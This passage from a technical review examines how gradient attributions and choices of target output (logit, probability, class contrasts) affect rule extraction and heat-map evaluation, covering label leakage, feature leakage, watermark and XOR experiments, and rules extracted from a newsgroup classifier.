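|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 98.90 | 32 | 75.65 | 63 |
| 100, 50 | 99.46 | 13 | 77.67 | 60 |
| 50, 100 | 99.97 | 2 | 83.19 | 26 |
| 50, 50 | 98.24 | 49 | 84.30 | 46 |

Gradients raised fidelity by 14 to 23 percentage points, and in three of the four cases they also gave fewer rules. The example rules in the paper come from the most accurate network. One of them, shortened here, is

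IF "hyperglycemia" = ++ AND "altered" = ++ AND "infection" = ++ AND "no infection" = 0 THEN septic

where ++ means that the term strongly favours the predicted class and 0 that it is absent. The full rule requires several other negating phrases to be absent too. It covers 17,466 training documents and is right about all of them.

This rule clearly resembles the true rule, since both require an infection, two signs of inflammation and no negation. But the true rule accepts any two of six signs, and this rule names only one of the 15 possible pairs. It covers so many documents because every document with keywords mentions all six signs.

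Another rule assigns documents to "non-septic" if "tachypnea", "hyperglycemia" and three other terms are all 0. It covers 16,015 training documents, almost exactly the 16,000 expected to contain no keywords. The condition "tachypnea = 0" should have been enough, because every document with keywords has a sentence about tachypnea. The other four conditions are probably there because UNRAVEL keeps only the 50 highest-scoring skipgrams of each document, so 0 can also mean that a term is present but did not score high enough to be kept.

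The two extracted rules have a fidelity of 99.97%, disagreeing with the network on only about two of the 7,000 test documents. The network labels 92.0% of documents correctly, so the true labelling rule would have a fidelity of only about 92%. The extracted rules do much better because they also reproduce nearly all of the network's roughly 560 mistakes on the test documents.

The network may have learned a simpler rule than the true one, which would have made its mistakes systematic. Its behaviour was still not easy to summarise from the words alone, since 26 rules about the presence of skipgrams reached only 83%. Replacing skipgrams with single words, which removes phrases such as "no infection" from the rules, still gave two rules and 99.97%, so the information about negation must have come from the attribution scores.

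The scores could have supplied this information legitimately, since a negation can change the sign of the score for "infection". They could also have leaked the label. Sushil and colleagues computed every score for the predicted class, so the score for a word that always favours "septic" would change sign with the prediction.

One of their heat maps fits the second explanation. It comes from the same network with the two rules and shows a document that the network called non-septic. "Hyperglycemia" and "altered mental status" have strongly negative scores. If "hyperglycemia" is positive whenever this network predicts "septic", two rules are enough:

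1. IF "hyperglycemia" is positive THEN septic
2. ELSE non-septic

These rules would be almost perfectly faithful but would reveal nothing about how the network handles infection or negation. The paper doesn't print the two actual rules, so it is unknown whether they resemble these. Sushil and colleagues did not test for leakage, so it remains only a possible explanation.

One could test for leakage by computing every score for "septic", even in documents that the network classifies as non-septic, and learning the rules again. If the original scores are gradients of a probability, computing the new ones only requires reversing the signs in documents with a "non-septic" prediction. "Hyperglycemia" would then keep a positive sign wherever it favours sepsis, while "infection" could still change sign because of a negation. Fidelity near 99.97% with a handful of rules would be evidence against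 leakage, while a fall towards 83% would suggest that much of the improvement came from the predicted class.

A second control would use only the presence or absence of the 5,000 skipgrams that UNRAVEL selected. In the published comparison, the rules without gradients lack signs and also use different skipgrams, so better skipgrams may account for part of the gap.

### Do large gradients mark the right features?

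Leakage concerns the sign of a gradient, but rule extractors also use its size to decide which features to keep. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021), Shah, Jain and Netrapalli tested the assumption that features with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. They took gradients of the predicted class's logit and ignored their signs.

To compute their measure, DiffROAR, they kept the $k$% of pixels with the largest gradients in each image, set the rest to zero, and trained a new network on the resulting images. They trained a second network on images that kept only the $k$% of pixels with the smallest gradients. DiffROAR is the first network's accuracy minus the second's. It should be positive if large gradients mark informative pixels, and it is zero on average if the pixels are ranked at random.

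DiffROAR depended on the dataset. On photographs of house numbers, it was positive for an ordinary fully connected network. On pictures of clothing, it was mostly no better than for a random ranking. On two sets of photographs of objects and animals, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, it was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful. DiffROAR was much higher for networks with adversarial training, which teaches them to resist small malicious changes to the input. On the house numbers, with 10% of the pixels, the difference was roughly 10 to 30 percentage points.

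In these photographs nobody knows which pixels the original network used, and the new networks may use different ones. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a patch of lines that is the same for both classes. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the patch hardly ever changed a prediction, yet their gradients highlighted both blocks.

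In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the gradient for one image highlighted places where the digit appears in *other* images. They call this feature leakage, which is different from label leakage. When they always put the digit at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

They also proved a version of this for simplified data. Each input has $d$ blocks, and a single block among the first half carries the signal. The other half never does. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose loss $L$ has gradients of size

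$$\left\lVert \nabla_{x_j} L \right\rVert = \begin{cases} c > 0 & \text{for every } j \le d/2 \\ 0 & \text{for every } j > d/2 \end{cases}$$

The gradient rules out blocks that never matter, but gives the same weight to every block that might matter. The theorem guarantees only that such a classifier exists, but a trained network with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way on data with ten blocks of one number each.

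Gradient times input would solve the problem on those ten numbers, because nine of them are zero and the product is therefore zero everywhere except at the signal. Absent words in a bag of words also have a value of zero, so feature leakage is less of a problem for signed features than for saliency maps. Gradient times input would not help with BlockMNIST, where the pixels of the uninformative patch are not all zero. A ranking over the whole dataset, such as the root-mean-square score, should highlight everything that matters in at least one document.

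An appendix to *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) reports that rankings by signed gradients failed the DiffROAR test even for adversarially trained networks. The signs could still have been correct, because a signed ranking puts the strongest evidence against the predicted class at the bottom, and that evidence can be as informative as the features at the top. The appendix also gives a case in which the test cannot work. If all the features are positive in one class and negative in the other, any feature identifies the class, so no ranking is better than another.

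### Watermarks that carry no information

Plain gradients, at least, depend heavily on what a network has learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked how far this holds for integrated gradients and four other attribution methods. They made three training sets from 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a clue to the class. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third, on none.

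Networks trained on the first set used the watermark as a clue. Their AUROC, the probability of ranking a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, was 0.92 on pictures like those in that set, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. For networks trained on the second set, the AUROC was about 0.89 with or without watermarks.

The watermark stood out only slightly more for the first kind of network than for the second, although it should stand out much more if attributions show what a network has learned. For all three kinds of network, pixels in the watermark's area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, depending on the method, while whether it had been informative or balanced during training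 explained 2% or 3%.

Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions mainly follow conspicuous features of the image. Inverting the colour scale, so that dark pixels had high values but the picture itself was unchanged, gave further evidence. With integrated gradients, a watermark now lowered the importance of its area for the first two kinds of network. Multiplying by the input could cause this reversal, since bright pixels now have values close to zero.

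Some of the attribution to watermarks may be justified, however. A network trained on balanced watermarks may need to detect them to discount them. Watermarks also affected networks trained without them, whose AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test pictures had watermarks. An uninformative feature can influence a model, and an attribution that shows this is correct about the model. The tiny difference in attributions between networks that used the watermark to classify and networks that did not is harder to defend.

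Clark and colleagues took absolute values and tested only one type of network, so the experiment provides little evidence about signs or text. For rule extraction, it is mainly a reason for caution about choosing features by the size of a product with the input, as UNRAVEL does when it ranks skipgrams. A word with an unusually long embedding vector might rank highly for that reason alone.

### Conjunctions and exclusive-or

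Exclusive-or (XOR), which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true, should be especially hard to explain with one score per feature. Whether a word counts for or against the class depends entirely on the other word. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are 1 if two words are present and 0 if not, and that a classifier gives class 1 the probability

$$y = a + b - 2ab, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial a} = 1 - 2b, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial b} = 1 - 2a.$$

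The signs of gradient times input for $a$ and $b$ are then:

| $a$, $b$ | Prediction | Class 1 as fixed target | Predicted class as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Class 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | Class 1 | +1, 0 | +1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | Class 1 | 0, +1 | 0, +1 |
| 1, 1 | Class 0 | −1, −1 | +1, +1 |

If the four combinations are equally common, RIPPER's first condition on the words themselves has no information gain, because half of the documents that contain $a$ are in class 1, the same proportion as in the whole collection. The predicted-class target doesn't help either, because every word that is present gets +1. With class 1 as the fixed target, "$a$ = +1 → class 1" and "$b$ = +1 → class 1" are both perfect rules.

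A fixed target can therefore remove leakage and also make signs more useful. But a reader of "$a$ = +1 → class 1" cannot see that $b$ must be absent, because the sign encodes that condition only implicitly.

Researchers have tested attributions on networks that learned logical formulas, though without passing the scores to a rule inducer. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, generated random formulas with 3 to 10 variables and trained networks to 100% accuracy on them. Their right answer is each variable's degree of responsibility, $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other variables that one must change before this variable can decide the outcome. They measured the distance from it with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match:

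| Method | Formulas with AND and OR | Formulas that may also have NOT and XOR |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.047–0.075 | 0.059–0.106 |
| Plain gradient | 0.131–0.159 | 0.106–0.128 |
| Gradient times input | 0.339–0.499 | 0.279–0.400 |

Integrated gradients came closest in both columns and, as expected, got worse when NOT and XOR were allowed. The other two methods did not get worse, perhaps because both inputs of an XOR are always decisive, so spreading the score evenly is correct.

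Gradient times input did badly throughout. If the networks received "false" as 0, every false variable would score 0, even when it determined the answer. This would fit the results of a further test, in which Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues counted how often the highest-scoring variables were exactly the relevant ones. Gradient times input scored 64% for OR, where a true input usually decides the outcome, and 14% for AND, where a false one usually does. This problem affects a rule inducer less, because it can use a score of zero as a condition.

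The divergence also doesn't capture the difference between AND and OR when both inputs are true, which matters for rules. The inputs' responsibilities are then 1 and 1 for AND, but ½ and ½ for OR. Comparing them as distributions means scaling each pair to add up to one, which makes the pairs identical, so a method can score perfectly here without distinguishing AND from OR.

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the networks' weights by hand, so they knew what each network computed. On the AND and OR networks, integrated gradients made no errors, while gradient times input had mean squared errors of 0.09 and 3.29. On networks that learned the same functions from data, both methods made small errors.

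Another of their tests, which directly concerns the target output, includes features that add the same amount to every logit and should therefore score zero. Gradient times input and integrated gradients passed when the target was a probability. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in 2017, failed badly as implemented in a widely used software library. Lee and colleagues traced the failure to how the library subtracted the mean over the classes. It did so when the target was a probability, whereas DeepLIFT's inventors had recommended doing so when the target was a logit. When the subtraction was applied to logits, the error was zero.

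Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024), in *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, used datasets that combine AND, OR and XOR and contain every possible combination of inputs, so a network with perfect accuracy must have learned the whole function. As a baseline, they included inputs that had no effect on the label. They masked low-scoring inputs, trained new networks on what was left, and found that the order of the scores can itself carry information about the class, which is the encoding problem described in the previous section. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, also found that many methods gave the irrelevant inputs scores above zero. They recommend scores for pairs of inputs, which distinguish logical relations better. A rule inducer could use these scores as extra features, but 1,000 words make almost 500,000 pairs.

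The errors are larger when class scores include products of continuous features. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, generated data with three classes and 20 features, 14 of them noise. The score for the first class, for example, was $x_0 x_1 + x_2$. With the predicted class as the target, integrated gradients assigned 53% of the total attribution to noise features, and gradient times input assigned 54%. An even spread over all features would have assigned them 70%. When the scores were weighted sums, with 15 noise features, the two methods assigned 25% and 30% to noise.

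The networks themselves may explain part of this. They reached 100% accuracy on training data with random errors in the labels, and 84% on new data, so they had probably used the noise features to memorise some examples. Attributions that pointed to those features would then have correctly described how the networks worked.

Katakam's right answers also assume that the output to be explained is the score of one class alone. But a network trained on labels can add any shared term to all its logits without changing its predictions. An attribution that correctly explained why the first class beat the others would be penalized for including $x_3$, which does not appear in that class's score but helps determine whether it wins.

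## Perturbation tests of different target outputs

When nobody knows which features a network uses, researchers can change or hide the features that an attribution selects and measure how the output changes. Several experiments since 2022 have used this test to compare target outputs. All of them test heat maps for image classifiers, and none uses the attributions to induce rules, so they provide only indirect evidence about rule extraction.

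### Nudging every pixel

Wang and Wang tested nine networks on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For the correct class of each image, they took the gradients of four targets: the logit, and the contrasts with the mean rival, the runner-up and the weighted rivals. They then moved every pixel $x_i$ slightly in the direction of its gradient $g_i$,

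$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \frac{\epsilon}{n}\, \operatorname{sign}(g_i),$$

and took 1, 2 or 10 such steps ($n$), with $\epsilon$ as the limit on the total change.

The weighted contrast raised accuracy and the probability of the correct class more than any other target did. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the experiment and also found that the weighted and runner-up contrasts raised probability and accuracy, while the plain logit and the mean contrast raised the logit.

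In document A of the three-document example, the electronics logit can rise without gaining much on the medicine logit. The electronics logit has positive derivatives for "circuit" and "just". Adding 0.1 to both words raises it by 0.3, but its lead over the medicine logit grows by only 0.1 because that logit rises too. The contrast, electronics minus medicine, has a negative derivative for "just", so adding 0.1 to "circuit" and subtracting 0.1 from "just" increases the lead by 0.3, although the electronics logit rises by only 0.1.

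Part of the result follows from calculus. For small changes, following the sign of an output's gradient raises that output more than any other change within the same limit. The gradients of the weighted contrast and the probability have the same signs, so the weighted contrast was bound to do well when the score was the probability. Eriksson and colleagues call the results "very expected" for this reason. The accuracy figures and the failure of the mean contrast are more informative. Accuracy depends on which class has the highest output, and the closest competing class is only one of the 999 that the mean contrast averages.

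The reproduction also revealed two errors in the published method. The equation for keeping pixels within their limits swapped the maximum and minimum, and $\epsilon$ was 0.003 rather than the stated 0.001. Neither error seems to affect the conclusion, because the steps cannot add up to more than $\epsilon$ anyway, and on a scale from 0 to 1 both values of $\epsilon$ are smaller than the difference between adjacent brightness levels in an ordinary 256-level image.

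### Keeping the evidence for one class

A second experiment used Grad-CAM. The inner layer it works on consists of feature maps $A^k$, coarse grids that record where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the target's gradient over the $Z$ cells of each map and uses the averages as weights:

$$H = \sum_k \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \right) A^k.$$

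The usual version then sets negative values to zero. Wang and Wang kept them, so each heat map $H$ divides the image into regions that count for the target and regions that count against it.

They fine-tuned a network on each of five collections of similar-looking classes, such as 200 species of bird, and selected images in which the second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. For these images they blurred everything except the positive regions, or everything except the negative ones. The outcome was the second class's share of the top two, $e^{z_2}/(e^{z_1}+e^{z_2})$. Keeping the positive regions for the second class should raise it, and keeping the negative regions should lower it:

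| Images | Before | Positive kept, logit | Positive kept, contrast | Negative kept, logit | Negative kept, contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
| Birds (reproduction) | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 | 0.402 | 0.199 |
| Aircraft | 0.307 | 0.617 | 0.826 | 0.352 | 0.145 |
| Food | 0.286 | 0.669 | 0.888 | 0.317 | 0.085 |
| Flowers | 0.285 | 0.539 | 0.805 | 0.369 | 0.110 |
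| Cars | 0.279 | 0.552 | 0.830 | 0.405 | 0.102 |

When the target is the weighted contrast, keeping the positive regions raises the second class's share and keeping the negative regions lowers it, as expected, in every row. When the target is the logit, keeping the negative regions raises the share instead. In the original bird experiment, it raises the share slightly more than keeping the positive regions does, so the signs of the logit map did not help show which of the two birds a region favoured.

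Some of the change in the second class's share is probably unrelated to the heat maps. By definition, that class starts with a share below 0.5, so damage to the image that makes the network less certain would push the share towards 0.5. Neither paper reports a control with randomly chosen regions. But a shift towards 0.5 cannot explain shares of 0.759 or 0.199.

The measure again favors the contrast, because the share depends only on the difference between two logits. The experiment also covers only close decisions. When Eriksson and colleagues used bird images whose second class had a probability below 0.1, keeping the positive regions for the top class changed its share from 0.985 to 0.981 with the logit and 0.979 with the contrast. They suggest that the other classes' contributions cancel out when none of those classes stands out. The share also had little room to rise above 0.985. When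 they kept the negative regions, the two targets still differed, with a share of 0.442 for the logit and 0.351 for the contrast.

Eriksson and colleagues could not reproduce the look of the heat maps. Their maps had much larger negative areas, whereas Wang and Wang had reported that logit maps are mostly positive. Wang and Wang did not explain how they drew their maps, so the cause is unknown. The contrast also did not carry over equally well to other methods. The variant XGradCAM gave similar masking results, but FullGrad, which also uses the network's constant terms, produced maps that were negative everywhere until rescaled. For vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, most Grad-CAM maps made no sense with either target.

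### A trigger with a known location

Another weakness of blurring is that a network may react to the blur itself. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) reduced this problem in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* by controlling what caused the prediction. They added a trigger, such as a faint watermark, to some training images and relabelled those images as one chosen class. The trained network then assigned images with the trigger to that class, in some cases 100% of the time.

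When a trigger makes a network choose a planted class, an attribution for that class should highlight the trigger. One test replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the corresponding pixels from the clean original and counted how often the network still chose the planted class. It also measured how much of the trigger the selected pixels covered. The test compared nine attribution methods on three datasets: small photographs, traffic signs and ImageNet.

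No target output was best in every test. Grad-CAM and FullGrad did better with probabilities, while integrated gradients and its relatives did better with logits. Plain gradients and similar methods had mixed results on the first measure but covered more of the trigger with logits. This agrees with Wang and Wang, who concede that logit maps locate objects better. But the result for integrated gradients goes against Lerma and Lucas's advice to use probabilities. The gap between targets shrank as the number of classes grew, although the datasets also differ in image size and content.

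The results for contrastive targets are hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues write that these targets matched their preferred settings for FullGrad and the integrated-gradients family but not for Grad-CAM or plain gradients, yet their summary lists Grad-CAM's family among the successes. The mismatch for Grad-CAM is also odd because their preferred setting for it was the probability, whose gradient is a positive multiple of the weighted contrast's. The two targets should therefore rank the pixels identically. If Yang and colleagues used the weighted contrast, the mismatch must come from the implementation or from rounding.

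Each trigger also belongs to a single class by design. The benchmark is therefore a good test of whether an attribution finds a decisive feature, but it provides little evidence about features that two classes share, where a contrast should matter most.

### Changing the network instead of the image

Piland and colleagues judged pixel-deletion tests unsuitable for their fine-tuning experiment, which moved heat maps to the borders of the picture. Instead, they compared each network's maps for 5,000 ImageNet images before and after fine-tuning. The table gives the mean squared difference between the two sets of Grad-CAM maps, with values scaled from 0 to 1. A lower number means a more stable map.

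| Target | DenseNet | ResNet | Inception | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| Contrast with mean rival | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| Contrast with runner-up | 0.120 | 0.091 | 0.124 | 0.086 |
| Contrast with weighted rivals | 0.105 | 0.080 | 0.113 | 0.081 |

The mean contrast was the most stable on three networks and the least stable on ConvNeXt. Before fine-tuning, its maps differed from the logit maps by less than 0.001 on all four networks. Fine-tuning may therefore have added a term that all the logits share, which every contrast cancels. But the maps for the other two contrasts also change whenever a different class ranks second.

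However, a stable map isn't necessarily correct, since a map that never changed would get a perfect score. Someone who knew that an auditor used contrasts could also presumably fine-tune a network against those instead.

### Explanations that hardly differ between classes

An explanation that highlights the same pixels for "terrier" as for "poodle" cannot show why the network chose terrier. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) tests for this overlap. For each image, it compares heat maps for the two most probable classes and measures how many of the top 5% of pixels they share. A method passes if the median overlap is significantly below half. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM with the logit as target passed on DenseNet but failed on ResNet, VGG and ConvNeXt.

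Their own method, CASE, passed on all four. It takes the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target, averages their logit gradients into $\bar g$, and removes from the target's gradient $g$ the part that points in the same direction:

$$g_\perp = g - \frac{g \cdot \bar g}{\lVert \bar g \rVert^2}\, \bar g.$$

This formula differs from subtracting the rivals' average logit. For document A, with medicine and space as the rivals, it subtracts only about 35% of their average gradient. "Just" then scores +0.47, whereas subtracting the full average gives −0.5. A rule inducer would therefore receive opposite signs from two methods that both count as contrastive.

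Low overlap is easy to achieve, since two random maps would share only about 5% of their top pixels. Williamson and colleagues therefore also removed the top 5% of pixels and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell. CASE and Grad-CAM did not differ significantly on any network. On ResNet, for instance, the falls were 0.141 and 0.136. On VGG, LayerCAM and ScoreCAM significantly outperformed CASE. Williamson and colleagues report the same for Grad-CAM++, but its fall of 0.102 was smaller than CASE's 0.132. When they took the maps from a later layer of DenseNet, four of the five older methods no longer passed the overlap test.

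A fall in one class's probability may be the wrong measure for an attribution that contrasts classes. In *Finer-CAM*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) subtract 60% of a similar class's logit from the target's logit and average the results over three such classes. On photographs of 525 bird species, this barely changed the standard deletion score, which tracks only the target's probability as pixels are removed. The score was 0.076 for the contrast and 0.079 for the logit alone, where lower is better. They then measured how much more the target's probability fell than that of its closest rival. After they removed the top 5% of pixels, the difference was 0.174 for the logit and 0.192 for the contrast. It was 0.198 with the runner-up as the only rival, but they acknowledge that this version directly optimises the measure. With the fourth-ranked class as the rival, the gain disappeared.

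A fall in the score may not show that a heat map found relevant pixels, because deleting random regions can also lower the score. In *endoExplain* (2026), an audit of classifiers for colonoscopy images, random deletion lowered the target logit by an average of 0.562 over 1,000 images. The best of five heat-map methods lowered it by only 0.321, and the other four did not lower it at all. The *CASE* and *Finer-CAM* comparisons can still rank methods against one another, but without a random control they don't show how much of each fall comes from removing the right pixels.

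### Margins between pairs of classes

The features in *Contrastive Concept Importance* are closer to the conditions of a rule. For each class, the method breaks the activity of a late ResNet-50 layer into ten recurring patterns, or concepts, each present in an image to some degree. It then applies integrated gradients to the difference between two logits, using the absence of all ten concepts as the reference input.

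The test covered 202 pairs of ImageNet classes. Removing the two highest-ranked concepts changed the difference between the logits more than removing two random ones did. The advantage over an ordinary single-class ranking was clearest for concepts that favour the rival class, which a single-class ranking isn't designed to find. As in the earlier experiments, the test measures the same quantity that the attribution explains.

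Splitting each score into its effects on the two logits gives the most useful result for rules. The network often confuses beagles with English foxhounds, and for this pair several important concepts raised both logits, so their effects largely cancelled out. One concept from the beagle set shifted the score towards the foxhound. The network confuses beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks less often, and for that pair more of the same ten concepts raised the beagle logit without raising the ridgeback logit much.

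Contrasting two classes does not fully cancel the evidence they share, though. Removing the top two concepts for beagle against foxhound also changed the network's output for dogs relative to everything else, so some shared evidence can remain if it helps one class slightly more than the other. These results come from one network, and the concepts only approximate its activity.

### What to expect in rules

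The following predictions are inferences from the image experiments and from the arithmetic of signs. Suppose that a linear classifier gives four words these weights, and that a post contains all of them:

| Word | Electronics | Cryptography | Sign for electronics logit | Sign for electronics minus cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| circuit | 2 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| chip | 2 | 2 | +1 | 0 |
| key | 1 | 3 | +1 | −1 |
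| encryption | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Conditions on words like "circuit", which support only one of the classes, should appear under both targets. "Chip = +1" should disappear under the contrast because the word supports both classes equally, just as the shared dog-like concepts partly disappeared. The condition on "key" should change sign. "Encryption = −1" should appear as a new condition because the word has no effect on the electronics logit but raises the rival's.

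Shared words should drop out reliably only if the method discards small scores before taking signs, or ranks features by the size of the contrast, as UNRAVEL could do when it selects skipgrams. Otherwise, "chip" would get the same +1 as "circuit" even if its weights were 2 and 1.99. In a network with hidden layers, this small difference might also change sign from one post to the next. Small scores matter less in heat maps, where they appear as faint patches, and a test that removes the top 5% of pixels leaves them in place.

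The choice of contrast also matters. If "chip" has no weight for medicine or space, the contrast with the mean of the three rivals is 2 − 2/3, or about 1.33, so "chip = +1" stays. To remove it, the contrast must be with cryptography alone or give cryptography most of the weight.

When two classes share little vocabulary, as medicine and space perhaps do, the logit and the contrast should select mostly the same supporting words. The two targets should differ mainly on words that favour the rival class, which a single logit can miss even when the classes have no vocabulary in common.

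## Rules extracted from classifiers trained on real data

Few studies have used gradients to extract rules from classifiers trained on real data. None of those described here extracts the rules again after changing only the target output. The newsgroup study comes closest, because it uses both the predicted class and the gold class as targets.

### Four newsgroup topics

The newsgroup classifier learned from about 535 posts on each topic, with another 60 per topic for tuning and 395 for testing. Its F-score on the test posts, measured against the correct labels, is 0.82. The rules that Sushil and colleagues extracted in 2018 reproduce its predictions for the same posts with an average F-score of 0.80:

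| Class | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Medicine | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Electronics | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Cryptography | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The F-score combines precision, the share of the rules' predictions for a class that are correct, and recall, the share of the posts the network puts in that class that the rules find. These results use the 1,000 features with the highest mutual information. Choosing features by the root-mean-square score instead gives an average F-score of 0.79.

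When the rules apply, they usually agree with the network, but they don't cover many of its predictions. The 15 electronics rules match 264 of the 411 test posts that the network assigns to electronics, and wrongly include 34 others. The other 147 posts assigned to electronics fall under the final "else: others" rule. The printed counts for all four classes add up to 507 posts out of 1,579, about a third, whose predictions the rules don't explain because the posts match no rule for the class the network assigned.

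Space is the easiest class to describe. Of its 20 rules, 17 test a single word, such as "orbit" or "shuttle", and the first rule ("space" = +1) is correct for 116 of the 118 posts it covers. Only 7 of the 15 electronics rules test a single word. Sushil and colleagues take this as a sign that the network more easily confuses electronics and cryptography.

Some rules also reflect accidents of the data. The rule that "photography" = +1 implies medicine holds for all 13 posts it covers, and one cryptography rule depends on "metzger", which looks like a surname.

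The score of 0.80 is closer to a best case than to a typical result, because Sushil and colleagues kept the best run for each class and scored it on the posts that RIPPER had learned from. RIPPER was unstable. Across random seeds and minimum rule sizes, the standard deviation of the score was around 10% for space, 14% for cryptography, 17% for electronics and 18% for medicine. Sushil and colleagues did not extract rules for the same predictions without gradients, so the gradients' contribution to the score is unknown.

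They then checked whether other good runs gave the same explanation, by comparing the chosen rules with every rule set whose F-score was within 1% of the best. On average, only 50% (cryptography) to 79% (space) of the rules matched exactly, yet the rule sets classified 94% to 97% of the posts identically. Some of that agreement is expected by chance, because most posts are classified as "others". The electronics rules pick 298 posts, and two rule sets that each picked that many at random would agree on 69% of posts. Even so, 94% is far above chance. Very different rule lists can describe the same predictions about equally well, so any one printed rule deserves little weight.

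### The predicted class against the gold class

Sushil and colleagues also learned two sets of rules to reproduce the correct labels of the training posts, one from the original features and one from signed features computed for the gold class. Three electronics rules appear in both sets, and the rules from signed features had an average F-score 2% higher than those from the original features. They think this is because the network's generalisation made the patterns easier for RIPPER to find.

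Label leakage could explain the same gain, because gold-class signs contain information about the very labels that RIPPER is trying to predict.

The 2% gap is also weak evidence of generalisation, because it apparently measures fit to the training posts. The counts printed beside the electronics rules give F-scores of 0.61 for the original features and 0.64 for the signed ones, a difference of about the reported size.

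The gap between that 0.64 and the 0.75 for electronics with the predicted-class target doesn't show that the predicted class is the better choice, because the two rule sets differ in three ways. The 0.75 rules use gradients of the predicted class to reproduce the network's predictions on 1,579 test posts, while the 0.64 rules use gradients of the gold class to reproduce the correct labels on more than 2,100 training posts. Any of these differences could account for the gap. A test of the target alone would keep the test posts and the network's predictions, and recompute only the signs, using gradients of the gold class.

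*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) provides some evidence about the other differences. It tested whether a network's predictions are easier to learn from than the original labels. Instead of gradients, it used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines the best candidates, to evolve rules for three medical datasets. The algorithm rewarded agreement with the correct labels in one condition and with a small network in the other. The rules used the same original features in both conditions, so no label could leak into them.

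They split each dataset in three ways into ordinary cases and cases with extreme values, which gave nine comparisons. Rules that imitated the network were more accurate on new ordinary cases in seven of the nine, by an average of 0.6 percentage points over all nine. On extreme cases they were more accurate in eight, by an average of 1.5 points. When the algorithm also rewarded short rule sets, they were more accurate in only four of the nine comparisons on either kind of case. A network can apparently smooth out some noise in the labels, but the benefit is small and depends on the rules being long. This is only indirect evidence about the newsgroups, where the labels stayed the same and the features changed.

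*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared rules fitted to a classifier's predictions with rules fitted to the correct labels. It extracted rules from language models fine-tuned on six two-class tasks, such as detecting spam and sarcasm, then refitted the rules to the correct labels without changing their variables. Average fidelity fell from 88.8% to 88.7%. On the 281 test examples that the classifiers got wrong, rules fitted to the predictions matched the classifier 66.2% of the time and rules fitted to the correct labels 63.7%, a difference of seven examples. The two kinds of label seldom differed because the classifiers were right on 85.5% to 98% of examples. The choice of labels would matter more with a less accurate classifier.

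### Signs of leakage in the printed rules

Sushil and colleagues did not test for leakage. Some of their published rules nevertheless look like what leakage would produce, starting with the first rule for electronics:

IF "just" = −1 AND "use" = +1 THEN electronics (24/24)

They read the −1 as showing that "just" makes electronics less probable, so it is odd that the condition helps to identify electronics posts without a single error. Neither word has much to do with electronics. Because the rule comes first in its list, no earlier rule had removed any posts, so no test post that the network assigned to another class has this combination of signs.

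A simple explanation is that the rule identifies the target output. Suppose the network treats "just" as weak evidence against electronics and "use" as weak evidence for it, wherever they occur. A post that contains both words then gets −1 for "just" and +1 for "use" when the target is electronics, and may well get different signs when the target is another class.

Two other rules make the point more sharply:

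- IF "just" = −1 AND "don" = +1 THEN electronics (11/11)
- IF "just" = −1 AND "don" = −1 THEN medicine (4/4)

"Don" is left over from "don't" after the software splits it. All 15 posts contain both words, so only the sign of "don" distinguishes the two groups. If the word slightly favours electronics over medicine in every post, it gets +1 when electronics is the target and −1 when medicine is, even though its effect on the network is the same.

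The signs may instead reflect a real effect of context, because the network's two hidden layers allow the effect of "don't" to depend on the rest of the post. Computing every sign for the electronics class, whatever the network predicted, would help decide between the two explanations. If "just" = −1 and "use" = +1 then also matched many posts about medicine or space, the original rule had a perfect record because the target class changed with the prediction. A simpler check would be to count the posts in each predicted class that contain both words.

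"Circuit" = 1 is the first electronics rule in both lists learned from the training posts. With the original features, the rule is correct for 53 of the 55 posts it covers, so two posts on other topics contain the word. With gold-class signs, it covers 53 posts and is correct for all of them. This is what should happen if the word favours electronics everywhere. In the two exceptions, the label sets the target to the correct class, say space, and "circuit" counts against space, so it gets −1 and the rule no longer covers those posts.

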